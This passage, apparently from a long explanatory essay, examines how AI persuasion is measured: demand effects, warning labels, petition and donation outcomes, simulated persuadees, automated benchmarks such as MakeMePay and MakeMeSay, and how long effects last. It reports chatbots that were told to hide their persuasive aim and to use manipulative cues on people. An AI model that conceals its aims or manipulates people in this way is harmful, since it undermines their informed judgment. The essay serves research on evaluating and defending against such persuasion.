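| Conversation | Researchers say they expect higher support | No hint | Researchers say they expect lower support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chatbot | 56 | 54 | 52 |
| Neutral chat | 49 | 47 | 45 |

The lowest plausible effect compares chatbot users who had the downward hint with neutral chatters who had the upward one:

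52 − 49 = 3 points

The highest reverses the hints:

56 − 45 = 11 points

So the ordinary estimate of 7 could be off by 4 points either way, but demand can't explain all of it.

De Quidt and colleagues ran seven experiments on 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 participants. In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either unpaid or for one cent per 100 points. With a weak hint about what the researchers wanted, the bounds on how much pay increased effort were 0.67 and 0.75 SD, so trying to please the researchers hardly mattered. A stronger hint, "You will do us a favor if you...", widened the bounds to 0.23 and 1.21 SD, a range that still excludes zero.

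Across all the tasks, the gap between responses to upward and downward hints averaged 0.13 SD with the mild wording and about 0.6 SD with the strong wording. On an opinion scale with an SD of 28, those gaps would be about 4 and 17 points. The invented table uses the 4-point gap. With the 17-point gap, the bounds on the 7-point effect would run from about −10 to 24, and the experiment could no longer show that the chatbot persuaded anyone.

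It's hard to say which wording is right for a chatbot study. De Quidt and colleagues think the mild hint is stronger than the cues in a typical experiment, but ten minutes of one-sided argument may be a stronger cue than a sentence in the instructions. If so, the mild bounds would be too narrow. The method also relies on people not defying the researchers, which looks fairly safe to assume, at least in economic games. When the same people played with and without a strong hint, about 65% moved in the hinted direction, 30% didn't change and only 5% moved the opposite way.

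### Little demand in surveys, but does that carry over?

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether participants try to confirm the researchers' hypothesis in survey experiments, the kind of study political scientists run most. They repeated five well-known experiments with over 12,000 respondents and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. On average, this didn't change the results. Offering a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis raised one treatment effect by 14 points and another by about 5 among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The bonus didn't change the results in the more representative samples.

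One reason may be that many respondents hardly took in what they read. A large share couldn't pick the hypothesis from a list of six or seven even after being told it. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) relays this objection from a researcher called Sood. If Sood is right, the finding is less reassuring for chatbot studies, which screen out inattentive people and keep the rest in conversation for ten minutes.

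Participants can also guess the purpose of a chatbot study much more easily. In the survey experiments, only about a third of people who hadn't been given the hypothesis identified it. Mummolo and Peterson calculated a worst case from people who had guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment. The next treatment appeared to affect these people 6 points more than it affected others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They made up 38% of the sample, so if demand explained the whole difference, it would have inflated the average effect by 2 or 3 points. If nearly everyone can guess the purpose of a persuasive chat, the same worst case comes to almost 6 points, nearly half of the 12.9-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for AI compared with a neutral chat.

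That is a pessimistic reading of a noisy estimate. According to theories of demand effects, much of the effect comes from subtle cues given by a researcher in the room, and online chatbot studies don't have one. But the chatbot replies, answers objections and may thank people for their views, so some participants may feel they owe it a concession, as they would a friendly canvasser.

### Anthropic's freezing water

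Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* (April 2024) was an early attempt to measure such distortions in AI persuasion. The study had 3,832 participants and used single written arguments of about 250 words, not conversations. People rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it and rated it again. As a control, others read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings hardly changed, and Anthropic concluded that the control had worked as expected.

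The result shows that participants weren't clicking at random or agreeing with whatever they read last, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they were trying to please the researchers. A polite participant can move from 4 to 5 on the ethics of space exploration without embarrassment, but would look foolish conceding that water doesn't freeze at 0°C. A better control would have paired a disputed claim with an argument too weak to persuade anyone, leaving politeness as the main reason to change a rating. Anthropic acknowledged that some participants might have exaggerated their shifts to seem persuadable, and that others might have stayed close to their first rating, hiding some of the persuasion.

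### Warning people about the chatbot

Participants in two 2026 studies were told that a chatbot was meant to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with the same chatbot, in a conversation presented as campaign outreach. One group saw no notice, another saw a label identifying their partner as an AI, and a third saw the label and a card that began "Important: This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and disclosed that it had been told to hide its aim.

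In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Their general warning stated that language models can present information selectively and "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate." Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would argue for.

| Experiment | Participants | Notice | Reduction in attitude change (points) | 95% interval |
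|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 60 policies | 1,500 | AI label, aim and instructions | 6.8 | 4.4 to 9.2 |
| Orchinik and Rand, housing | 1,992 | General warning | 1.8 | 0.7 to 2.9 |
| Orchinik and Rand, 15 political topics | 1,216 | General warning | 3.2 | −0.04 to 6.5 |
| The same experiment | 1,216 | General warning and direction | 3.5 | 0.1 to 6.9 |

In the British experiment, attitudes shifted by 12.6 points without a notice and by 6.3 with the full card. The AI label alone made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group realised they were talking to a chatbot anyway. Orchinik and Rand estimate a pooled reduction of 48% (interval 37% to 59%).

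"About half" is a rough estimate. Neither paper had a group that chatted about something neutral, so the shifts without a warning may include some drift. If 2 of the 12.6 points were drift, the card cut persuasion from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by about 60%. The reductions in points stay the same if the groups with and without a warning drifted equally.

Disclosure doesn't always work this well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain products to shoppers. When the researchers labelled those products sponsored and told shoppers in advance that the chatbot would promote some items, 55.5% still chose a promoted product, only slightly fewer than without the disclosure.

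### Was the missing half ever real?

The half that disappeared was not necessarily politeness. The card gave people a reason to discount the chatbot's arguments, and the people who never saw it may have been sincerely persuaded. Similarly, learning that a salesman works on commission is a good reason to trust him less, but it doesn't mean that his earlier customers only pretended to believe him.

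Other answers in the British experiment fit this explanation. People who saw the card said they had argued against the chatbot more in their heads, by 0.5 points on a 7-point scale. They also found the conversation more manipulative. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked these questions after the attitude question, so some people may have been explaining an answer they had already given.

Participants moved half as far with the card, which spelled out the desired answer. If they were simply trying to give the researchers that answer, they should have moved further.

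But the card stated what the campaign wanted, and participants may have guessed for themselves what the researchers wanted. Someone who reads a prominent warning before a conversation could guess that the study tests whether warnings work, and resist persuasion to oblige the researchers. Some of the reduction could therefore itself be a demand effect. Orchinik and Rand found no detectable difference between the general warning and the one that also gave the direction, but this doesn't settle whether demand contributed, because the chatbot's direction becomes obvious after a message or two. It would be more informative to use De Quidt and colleagues' method, telling some participants that the researchers expect the warning to work and others that they expect it to fail.

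Resistance also matters when interpreting older studies. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them. The results may therefore underestimate how persuasive a chatbot would be if it hid its purpose, even if politeness inflated them a little.

### Would politeness last for months?

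Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if participants were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted, the effects would be unlikely to last for months. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect was much smaller but still detectable, even though any urge to please a chatbot should have been gone by then.

However, people might remember an earlier answer and repeat it. Someone who said, to be polite, that she supported a policy in January may say so again in October because she wants to be consistent or assumes it must be her view. A control group doesn't correct for this, because its members have different earlier answers to repeat.

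Participants are unlikely to remember their exact answers after so long, particularly as many had several conversations on different policies, but they could more easily remember roughly which side they took. Researchers could test this by not asking a random subset of participants the question straight after the conversation. These participants would have no earlier answer to repeat, so if the later effect were just as large among them, memory could not explain it.

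The argument also applies only to the part of the effect that lasts. The part that fades may have been politeness, or real persuasion that people later forgot, and researchers can't tell which from a follow-up survey.

### Respondents who aren't reading, or aren't human

Some respondents have no idea what the researchers want because they aren't reading the questions. Orchinik and Rand excluded 312 of 2,361 recruits (13%) from their first experiment and 144 of 1,555 (9%) from their second for failing attention and bot checks. These figures don't show how many of those excluded were distracted people and how many were bots.

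In a randomised comparison, inattentive people usually make persuasion look weaker. If 13% of both groups answer at random, a true effect of 10 points shrinks to 8.7. In a before-and-after comparison, they usually make it look stronger, because regression to the mean is strongest for random answers. If a chatbot always argues against people's first answer, those who answer at random and start at 20 will average 50 the second time, an apparent shift of 30 points. If they make up a tenth of the participants who start at 20, they add 3 points to that group's average shift.

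AI systems that fill in surveys for money are harder to catch. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked recruits what they would change about the world and had GPT-4 judge whether the answer was coherent. This screen removed 56 people, and another 53 failed both attention checks. A current language model could easily write a coherent answer, so this kind of screen is better suited to catching careless humans than to catching AI systems.

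It is also unclear whether bots among the respondents would inflate or shrink the measured effect. Anthropic tried using models to judge persuasiveness in 2024 and suspected that they agreed too readily with whatever argument they read. Suppose 5% of respondents are bots that move 40 points after a persuasive chat and not at all after a neutral one. If the true effect among humans is 10 points, the measured effect would be 11.5, or 9.5 if the bots never moved. Unlike careless people, an agreeable bot that reads every word can inflate the effect even in a properly randomised experiment.

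## Does a changed answer mean changed behaviour?

Answering a question is different from acting, even for someone who reads every question and answers honestly. Campaigns, charities and swindlers want people to act, and some outcomes used in persuasion tests are much closer to action than others.

| Outcome | Example | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated reply | A language model playing a victim "hands over" $20 | None, because there is no person |
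| Opinion | Rating support for a policy from 0 to 100 | A moment's thought |
| Intention | Saying how likely you are to vote | Nothing yet |
| Cheap act | Signing a real petition, or giving away part of a £1 bonus | An email address or some pennies |
| Costly act | Voting on polling day, or donating every month | Time or real money |

The mock election in the Dispatches experiment measured intentions, even though 25 people cast a vote. The vote elected nobody, so choosing the wrong party had no consequences. In effect, the producers asked people how they would vote that day. The real election came more than two months later, after the participants had learned that the posts were fake. IBM's audience votes were even further from behaviour, since the audience only said which side of a motion it agreed with.

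An opinion study with a proper control group is better evidence of persuasion than a study that counts donations with nothing to compare them to, because measuring something closer to behaviour doesn't make up for a poor design.

### Signatures on real petitions

Five of the researchers behind the expert comparison also ran two preregistered experiments on political action with 14,779 people in the UK, published in April 2026. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight issues, each with a real petition, such as Compassion in World Farming's to end the suffering of mother pigs or the Woodland Trust's to protect trees.

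Participants rated their support for the petition on a 7-point scale, exchanged between 2 and 10 rounds of messages with a chatbot, and then rated their support again. A pop-up window then let them sign the petition with their name and email address, which went to the petition's own website. The chatbots had instructions to get the signature without revealing this aim. About a fifth of participants instead chatted about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

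The persuasive chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. A yes-or-no outcome can't have an SD above 0.5, so these effects are at least 0.26 and 0.39 SD. They are similar to the 0.36 SD shift in attitudes in Kalla's experiment.

The increase from 12.8 to 19.7 doesn't show that AI became more persuasive between September 2025 and March 2026. The second experiment used newer models, but it also used different instructions and replaced two of the petitions.

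A signature is harder to attribute to politeness than a rating, because even a polite participant might hesitate to give a campaign group her email address. But the request came during a paid study, so some people may still have signed to be polite.

Some of the effect may also come from the request to sign. The chatbots that talked about recycling didn't ask for signatures, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked. A group whose chatbot asked for a signature without giving reasons would have shown how much the arguments added.

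### Opinions and signatures came apart

The researchers also tested whether the chatbots that changed opinions most collected the most signatures. The correlation between the estimated effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across 8 in the second. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

Correlations over so few conditions are very imprecise. The standard formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The data are therefore compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

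Noise in the estimates also pulls the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of opinion effects × reliability of signature effects)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between conditions that reflects real differences rather than chance. The eight conditions in the second experiment were persuasion strategies that collected similar numbers of signatures, so much of the variation in signatures may have been noise. If the reliability was 0.8 for opinions and 0.3 for signatures, a true correlation of 0.6 between them would show up as about 0.3.

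The details give better reasons to think that opinions and signatures respond to different things. Information about the issue moved opinions most and signatures least. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

The second pattern is plausible. Someone who already rates a petition 7 out of 7 can't rate it any higher, but may never have got round to signing it. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 has changed their mind considerably and still has no reason to sign. The invented figures below show how this could happen with 50 supporters and 50 other people.

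| Group | Support after neutral chat (1 to 7) | Support after persuasive chat | Sign after neutral chat | Sign after persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 supporters | 6.5 | 6.6 | 20 | 35 |
| 50 others | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2 | 5 |

The chatbot produces 18 extra signatures, 15 of them from supporters, whose opinions hardly moved. Researchers who measured only opinions would conclude that the chatbot had almost no effect on supporters and a large effect on everyone else. That would mislead a campaign that wants signatures, because most of the extra ones come from supporters.

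Stated outcomes can therefore overstate a chatbot's practical effect if people change their answers and do nothing, or understate it if the chatbot gets people to act on views they already held. Researchers can't tell which error has occurred by measuring attitudes alone.

This matters for the expert comparison, whose three experiments on policy attitudes had the AI use the facts-first strategy. That strategy seems good at changing opinions but relatively poor at getting signatures, so the AI's lead over debaters didn't guarantee that it would be better at getting people to act.

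### Donations to Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this directly in a fourth experiment. Participants had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Afterwards they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

The researchers chose a task that suited the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve in practice, one of the strategies that had worked in the petition experiments.

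In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. In the November version of their abstract, they described it as more than three times as effective. Two sets of estimates fit these descriptions. Both are in percentage points of the £1 bonus, so one point is an extra penny per participant.

| Comparison | Estimates that fit "nearly three times" | Estimates that fit "more than three times" |
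|---|---|---|
| AI against neutral chat | 17.2 (11.3 to 23.1) | 21.3 |
| Canvassers against neutral chat | 6.4 (0.0 to 12.8) | 6.6 (1.5 to 11.6) |
| AI's lead over the canvassers | 10.8 (6.4 to 15.1) | 14.7 |
| Ratio of the two effects | 2.7 | 3.2 |

The ratio is the number most likely to reach a headline, and it is the least precise one in the table. It can be written as

ratio = 1 + (AI's lead ÷ canvassers' effect)

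which shows the problem. The canvassers' effect is small and uncertain, and dividing by a small, uncertain number gives a very uncertain answer. Suppose the lead really is 14.7 points. If the canvassers' true effect was 11.6, at the top of its interval, the AI was 2.3 times as effective. If it was 1.5, the AI was nearly 11 times as effective. In the other set of estimates the interval starts at zero, so the ratio has no upper limit at all.

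The AI's lead of about 11p to 15p per person is much better supported than the claim that it was "three times as effective", because the lead comes from comparing the AI and the canvassers directly. Even at the lower end of the only interval in the table, the AI raised 6.4p more per person.

In the smaller set of estimates, the share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave 12.9p more on average. The second figure is harder to interpret because it compares only donors, and different kinds of people may have donated in each group. If the AI won over some reluctant donors who gave only a little, they would have lowered its average donation.

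The participants' explanations are less useful. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them to rate their conversation partner on seven possible reasons for giving, such as emotional appeal, making a concrete plan and anticipated regret. The AI came out ahead on all seven, although it had instructions to use only one. It may have used all of them well. Or people who liked the conversation may have given it high marks for everything, in which case the ratings would be weak evidence of what made them donate.

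### Were the stakes too low?

Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because the canvassers asked for fractions of a pound, and responses to such small requests may be a poor guide to real donations. The researchers themselves call the behaviour "consequential but low-stakes".

The experiment differed greatly from real fundraising. The firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 Save the Children donors, or about £36.50 each. Participants could give no more than £1 from a bonus they had just received, which is easier to part with than money already in the bank. The economics were also very different. At £140 an hour, ten minutes of a canvasser's time cost about £23 and raised roughly 6p more than a chat about something else.

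But £1 was not trivial to these participants, who earned about £12 an hour, so the bonus was worth five minutes' work. Many of the actions that persuaders want also take little effort or money, such as a signature, a share or a small donation. The low stakes don't make the comparison between the AI and the canvassers unfair, since both were asking for part of the same £1.

It is unclear whether the AI would keep its lead when more money is involved. Larger sums might favour the canvassers, who normally rely on earning trust in person and couldn't do so in a text chat. They might also favour the AI, if people think harder about larger gifts and want more facts before deciding. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the amount. Bonuses in the first petition experiment ranged from 50p to £4, but even £4 is far less than £36.50.

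### From beliefs to actions in the same people

The Google DeepMind experiments measured beliefs and actions in the same people. After discussing a policy, participants could agree to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3. In the finance and health experiments, they could ask to see an adviser. They could also stake about £1 more on the investment mix they had chosen in the finance experiments, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement in the health experiments.

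This table compares the chatbot that had manipulative instructions with the information cards. The percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Topic | Outcome | Chatbot | Cards | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Switched sides | 49% | 31% | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Policy | Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 34% | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) |
| Policy | Donated | 15% | 12% | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
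| Finance | Switched majority holding | 65% | 35% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 17% | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) |
| Finance | Staked bonus money | 62% | 52% | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Health | Switched supplement | 55% | 46% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 21% | 20% | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Health | Gave up bonus for a trial | 11% | 10% | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

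At first sight, most of the effect on belief does not carry over to action. On policy, for example, the gap is 18 points for switching, but only 7 for the petition and 3 for donations.

Some of that shrinkage arises because the switching figures cover only people who started out on the other side, while the figures for actions cover everyone. Counted over everyone, the gap in switching is about 8 points for policy, 14 for finance and 3 for health, so the 7-point gap for the petition is nearly as large as the gap in policy beliefs. The effect on donations is still smaller, though they may have risen a little too, since the interval only just includes 1.

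The petition result is also hard to interpret, because participants were offered only the petition that matched their final opinion. The researchers defined success as signing a petition on the chatbot's side, so anyone the chatbot had failed to win over could not count as a success. If nobody who started on the chatbot's side left it, a rough calculation suggests that over half of the 7-point gap arose because more people saw that side's petition. On that reading, the chatbot changed opinions, and people then signed at roughly their usual rate.

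The finance result may not be due to persuasion. The chatbot argued for one fund over another, but participants could stake their bonus on whatever mix they had settled on. Talking about investing for ten minutes may have made them more confident about investing in general, whichever fund they preferred.

These actions also involved invented civic organisations, funds and supplements, and participants couldn't leave the browser window to look them up. If participants believed the story, their choices show what they would do with real money, but if they didn't, they were only answering another survey question.

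Willingness to act also varies between countries for reasons that may have nothing to do with persuasion. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to make commitments than those in Britain or the US, even though fewer of them became firmer in their beliefs. Those figures combine the chatbot and card groups, so they may reflect how readily people sign up for things, or what the bonus was worth to them. A researcher who counted signatures in India and Britain without a control group could easily mistake this for a difference in the AI's persuasive power.

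### When the persuadee is another AI

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and it would be unethical to test whether a chatbot can con people out of their savings, so developers and researchers also use simulated persuadees. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, the model plays a con artist and tries to get money from a second model, which has an imaginary $100. The payment is only text, though it looks like an act that costs the second model money.

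How well the result applies to people depends on how closely the second model imitates them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with real people in online discussions, where the person who started the discussion confirms whether a reply has changed their view. Models and people responded alike to the strongest cues but differed on finer ones. People were swayed more by new content and assertive language, and models more by formatting and how closely a reply stuck to the topic. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

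A model trained against such a persuadee could learn to write neatly formatted messages full of credentials, which might work less well on people. The wording of the test also matters, since every model became harder to persuade when the researchers asked it to judge the exchange as an outside observer instead of playing the person.

Simulated persuadees can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that the chatbot, when given manipulative instructions, used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants and 30.3% of its replies to people. Without those instructions, the figures were 22.3% and 8.8%. They think this is probably because simulated participants converse differently. The simulations also allowed more aggressive instructions than would have been acceptable with people, which may explain some of the difference.

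### Nine tests, seven winners

Dementaviciute and colleagues compared nine automated tests, and seven different models came first in at least one. The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was only 0.25, where 1 means the tests ranked the models in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

Even that may overstate how closely the tests agree on the frontier models, which matter most. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers, which were mostly the smaller ones, but 0.00 among the five frontier models (interval −0.16 to 0.19). The tests mostly rate small models as poor persuaders, but they differ on which of the strongest models is the most persuasive.

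One reason the average correlation was only 0.25 is that refusals score zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion, but it came last in MakeMeSay, where a model tries to trick another into saying a secret word, because it refused to play every time. Leaving out direct refusals raised the average correlation to 0.34.

Indirect refusals, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's corrections of false claims, can also affect test scores. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that supported the claim, the test's average correlation with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. A low score on such a test may show that a model has good safeguards and reveal little about how persuasive it would be without them.

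The rational persuasion tests agreed better with one another, at 0.56, but that doesn't prove they measure persuasion, because most of them also ranked the models much as a general test of knowledge and instruction-following did. One test had a 0.90 correlation with general capability, so it may have revealed little that a standard benchmark would not.

The choice of persuadee made a moderate difference. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini with a Claude model on two tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. But in a test of persuading someone to eat less meat, the models that did best with a persuadee assigned an easily persuaded personality tended to do slightly worse with a stubborn one (a correlation of −0.30).

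### Can an AI judge tell?

Some tests also use a language model to judge how persuasive or manipulative a message is. The model's reliability depends a lot on the task. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that GPT-4o and human judges agreed 77% of the time on which of two texts was more persuasive.

Manipulation is harder to judge. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used was about 95% accurate on clear examples. On difficult cases, chosen because an earlier version of the judge had flagged them, it matched human labels only 57% of the time.

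People disagreed about the difficult cases too. On a small sample, the experts agreed slightly more with the AI judge (0.15) than with laypeople (−0.05), but both scores were low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI judge may therefore be no worse than an untrained person at judging these cases, but a figure such as "30.3% of replies were manipulative" depends heavily on what the judge counts as manipulative. Such figures are safer for comparing two chatbots under the same judge than as exact percentages.

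Automated scores are useful for similar comparisons. A developer can run the same test on two versions of a model to see whether a change made it better at that task or more willing to attempt it, as long as they report refusals separately. They can repeat the tests thousands of times and include frauds that nobody should try on real people. But a simulated payment can't show how many people would pay. To estimate that, researchers would first have to test several of the same models on people, using a harmless request, and check that the models that do best in the simulation also get the most people to act.

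## How long do the effects last?

Most persuasion studies ask for people's opinions within minutes of the conversation, which is probably when the effect is largest. The arguments are fresh, participants haven't yet heard the other side, and any urge to be polite to the chatbot is at its strongest. Over the next few weeks, people forget much of what they heard, and friends, news and party leaders move them back towards their old view.

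Effects can also grow. Someone who discounts a claim because she distrusts its source may later remember the claim but forget the source, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. Warnings about a chatbot could wear off this way if people forget them sooner than the arguments.

### Measuring durability

Durability is the share of the immediate effect that remains later:

durability = later effect ÷ immediate effect

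The immediate and later effects should both be differences from a control group, measured in the same people. In the invented example of the four-day school week, the chatbot group averaged 54 after the conversation and the neutral group 47, an effect of 7 points. If the averages a month later are 49 and 46, the later effect is 3 points, and durability is 3/7, or 43%.

A researcher who didn't contact the control group again would have to measure both effects from the starting average of 40. The results would be 14 and 9 points, so durability would appear to be 64%.

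### The follow-ups so far

The most durable result comes from an experiment on false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo discuss conspiracy theories with 2,190 people who believed in them. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", according to a passage quoted by Nieman Lab. Effects on political opinions have faded much more.

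| Study | Outcome | Time since conversation | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | All of the effect, as first published |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Agreement with political positions | 1 month | 36% or 42%, in two sets of conversations |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference for Harris or Trump | 41 days | 25% to 34%, depending on the method |
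| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | Policy attitudes | Median 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points (14%) |
| The same study, human persuaders | Policy attitudes | Median 10 months | 0.4 of 7.3 points (5%) |
| The same study, AI and canvassers | Giving from a £1 bonus | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The conspiracy result needs some caution because the figures above predate a correction. The study's data archive, *Data from* (2024), gained a file of correction data in September 2026, and its abstract now refers to 2,044 people in the main analyses.

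In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants about the same policies again in September 2026. The AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3), so some of it probably lasted. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's lead over them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 and decided again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 points to 1.4, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so even at the top of the interval about two-thirds of the lead had disappeared.

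The figures suggest that the effects fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of an effect survived each month, a 12.9-point effect would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, but the observed effect was 1.9 points. However, the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies with different AI models. Researchers would have to question the same people several times to find out how the effect declines.

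### Why a correction might last longer

If people learn that a supposed proof of a conspiracy has an ordinary explanation, that explanation stays true. They can recall it, or at least that there was one, when the theory comes up again. A policy opinion depends more on the considerations for and against that people have in mind at the time. A chatbot may add ten considerations on one side, but people will soon forget most of them and hear new ones on the other side.

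The conversations also differed in how personal they were. The conspiracy believers discussed a theory they had chosen, and the chatbot responded to their own reasons for believing it. In the policy studies, participants usually discussed a position the researchers had assigned. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, tested eight versions of the debunking conversation and found the effect in most of them. This makes it less likely that the effect depends on one feature of the conversation, but doesn't explain why it lasts.

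These explanations are plausible but untested, because none of the studies in the table gave comparable people both kinds of conversation and followed them for the same length of time. Presidential preferences may also be unusually hard to change for long, because constant news about the candidates could have pulled Americans back towards their original views. A follow-up in Canada or Poland would have helped to test this, because *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports that the immediate effects there were about as large as those reported for conspiracy debunking. But the researchers contacted only the American voters again.

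### Advertising and canvassing

The effects of political advertising can fade very quickly. In 2006, the Texas governor's re-election campaign let researchers randomise when its television advertisements started in each area and how often they ran. In 2011, Alan Gerber and colleagues reported that the advertisements had strong but short-lived effects on voting preferences. The effects are also usually small to begin with. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

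The effects of doorstep conversations have lasted longer. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that a ten-minute visit from a canvasser reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The canvassers encouraged people to take another person's perspective, which is quite different from supplying facts about a policy.

Talking to a human does not by itself make persuasion last. In the expert comparison, debaters, canvassers and laypeople typed policy arguments to strangers, and about 5% of the effect lasted across the three groups. The method may matter more than who uses it, though the topic and the shorter follow-up could also explain why the doorstep result looks better.

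The choice of the "best" strategy for a chatbot may also depend on when researchers measure the effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* ranked deep canvassing, which resembles the doorstep method, among the weaker strategies, based on answers given straight after the chat. If its effects fade more slowly than those of other strategies, the order could reverse within a few months.

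### People who don't come back

Some participants ignore the second survey, and those who return may be the ones who were persuaded most. Suppose 200 people talk to a chatbot that raises everyone's rating from 47 to 57, while another 200 have a neutral chat and stay at 47. A month later, half of the chatbot group are still at 57 and the other half are back at 47. The true effect after a month is therefore 5 points, or 50% of the original effect.

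Now suppose that people who still hold the new view are more willing to answer questions about it.

| Chatbot group a month later | Number | Number who return | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still persuaded | 100 | 90 | 57 |
| Back to their old view | 100 | 50 | 47 |

The 140 people who return average 53.4. If 140 people from the neutral group also return and still average 47, the later effect appears to be 6.4 points and durability 64%. The return rate is 70% in both groups, so comparing return rates would not reveal the problem.

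A cautious researcher can assume that the effect vanished in everyone who stayed away. In the example, this gives an effect of 4.5 points, or 45%, slightly below the truth. Lin and colleagues made the same assumption about the 16% of participants who didn't return, and their estimate of what remained fell from 34% to 25%. They also detected no difference between the two chatbots in who came back, and most of the participants' recorded characteristics were well balanced. Those checks are reassuring, but they can't show whether the missing people had gone back to their old views.

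Dropout was higher in the expert comparison, where about 31% of participants in the policy experiments didn't return. Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates for people who had talked to AI and to humans, and the AI's lead remained after they corrected for differences in who returned. If the AI's effect had disappeared in everyone who didn't return, the average effect would be about 1.3 points, or 10% of the original effect, instead of 1.9.

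Some people also drop out before giving their first answer after the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, only 2% to 4% did so, but there was some evidence that the rate varied between conditions. When the researchers filled in each missing answer with the person's original rating, as if the conversation had had no effect, their main results hardly changed.

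### Following only the people who moved

Telephoning only the people who switched sides at a live event can show how stable their new answers are, but not how much of the chatbot's effect lasted. If 8 of 12 switchers still hold their new view, a producer might announce that "two-thirds of the effect lasted". But some of the 12 would have switched without the chatbot, and their new answers may last just as well. To measure how much of the effect lasted, the producer would need to contact everyone who took part, as well as a control group.

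The widely reported finding, that a third of the effect on American voters lasted over a month, has a related weakness. Vargiu and Nai cite it to counter the objection that the shifts were volatile. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* described the effects a month later as weaker but still evident.

The figure comes from a regression that predicts each person's change at the follow-up from their change straight after the conversation. The slope was 0.34 (interval 0.23 to 0.44), so people who had first moved 10 points were still, on average, about 3.4 points from where they started. Lin and colleagues preregistered this approach because it has more statistical power than directly comparing the groups that talked to each chatbot. In their simulations, it detected a lasting effect 85% of the time, compared with 41% for the direct comparison.

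But the slope can be positive even if the chatbot did nothing. Suppose a participant means to answer 65 and carelessly clicks 60. She answers 65 after the chat and 65 again a month later. Her five-point "change" has lasted perfectly, although nobody persuaded her of anything. If answers were equally spread out on all three occasions, and any two of them had a correlation of 0.9, a useless chatbot would produce a slope of

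0.9 ÷ (1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.47

which is higher than the one in the study. The regression included each person's first answer, but that doesn't remove the problem, because the first answer contains the slip.

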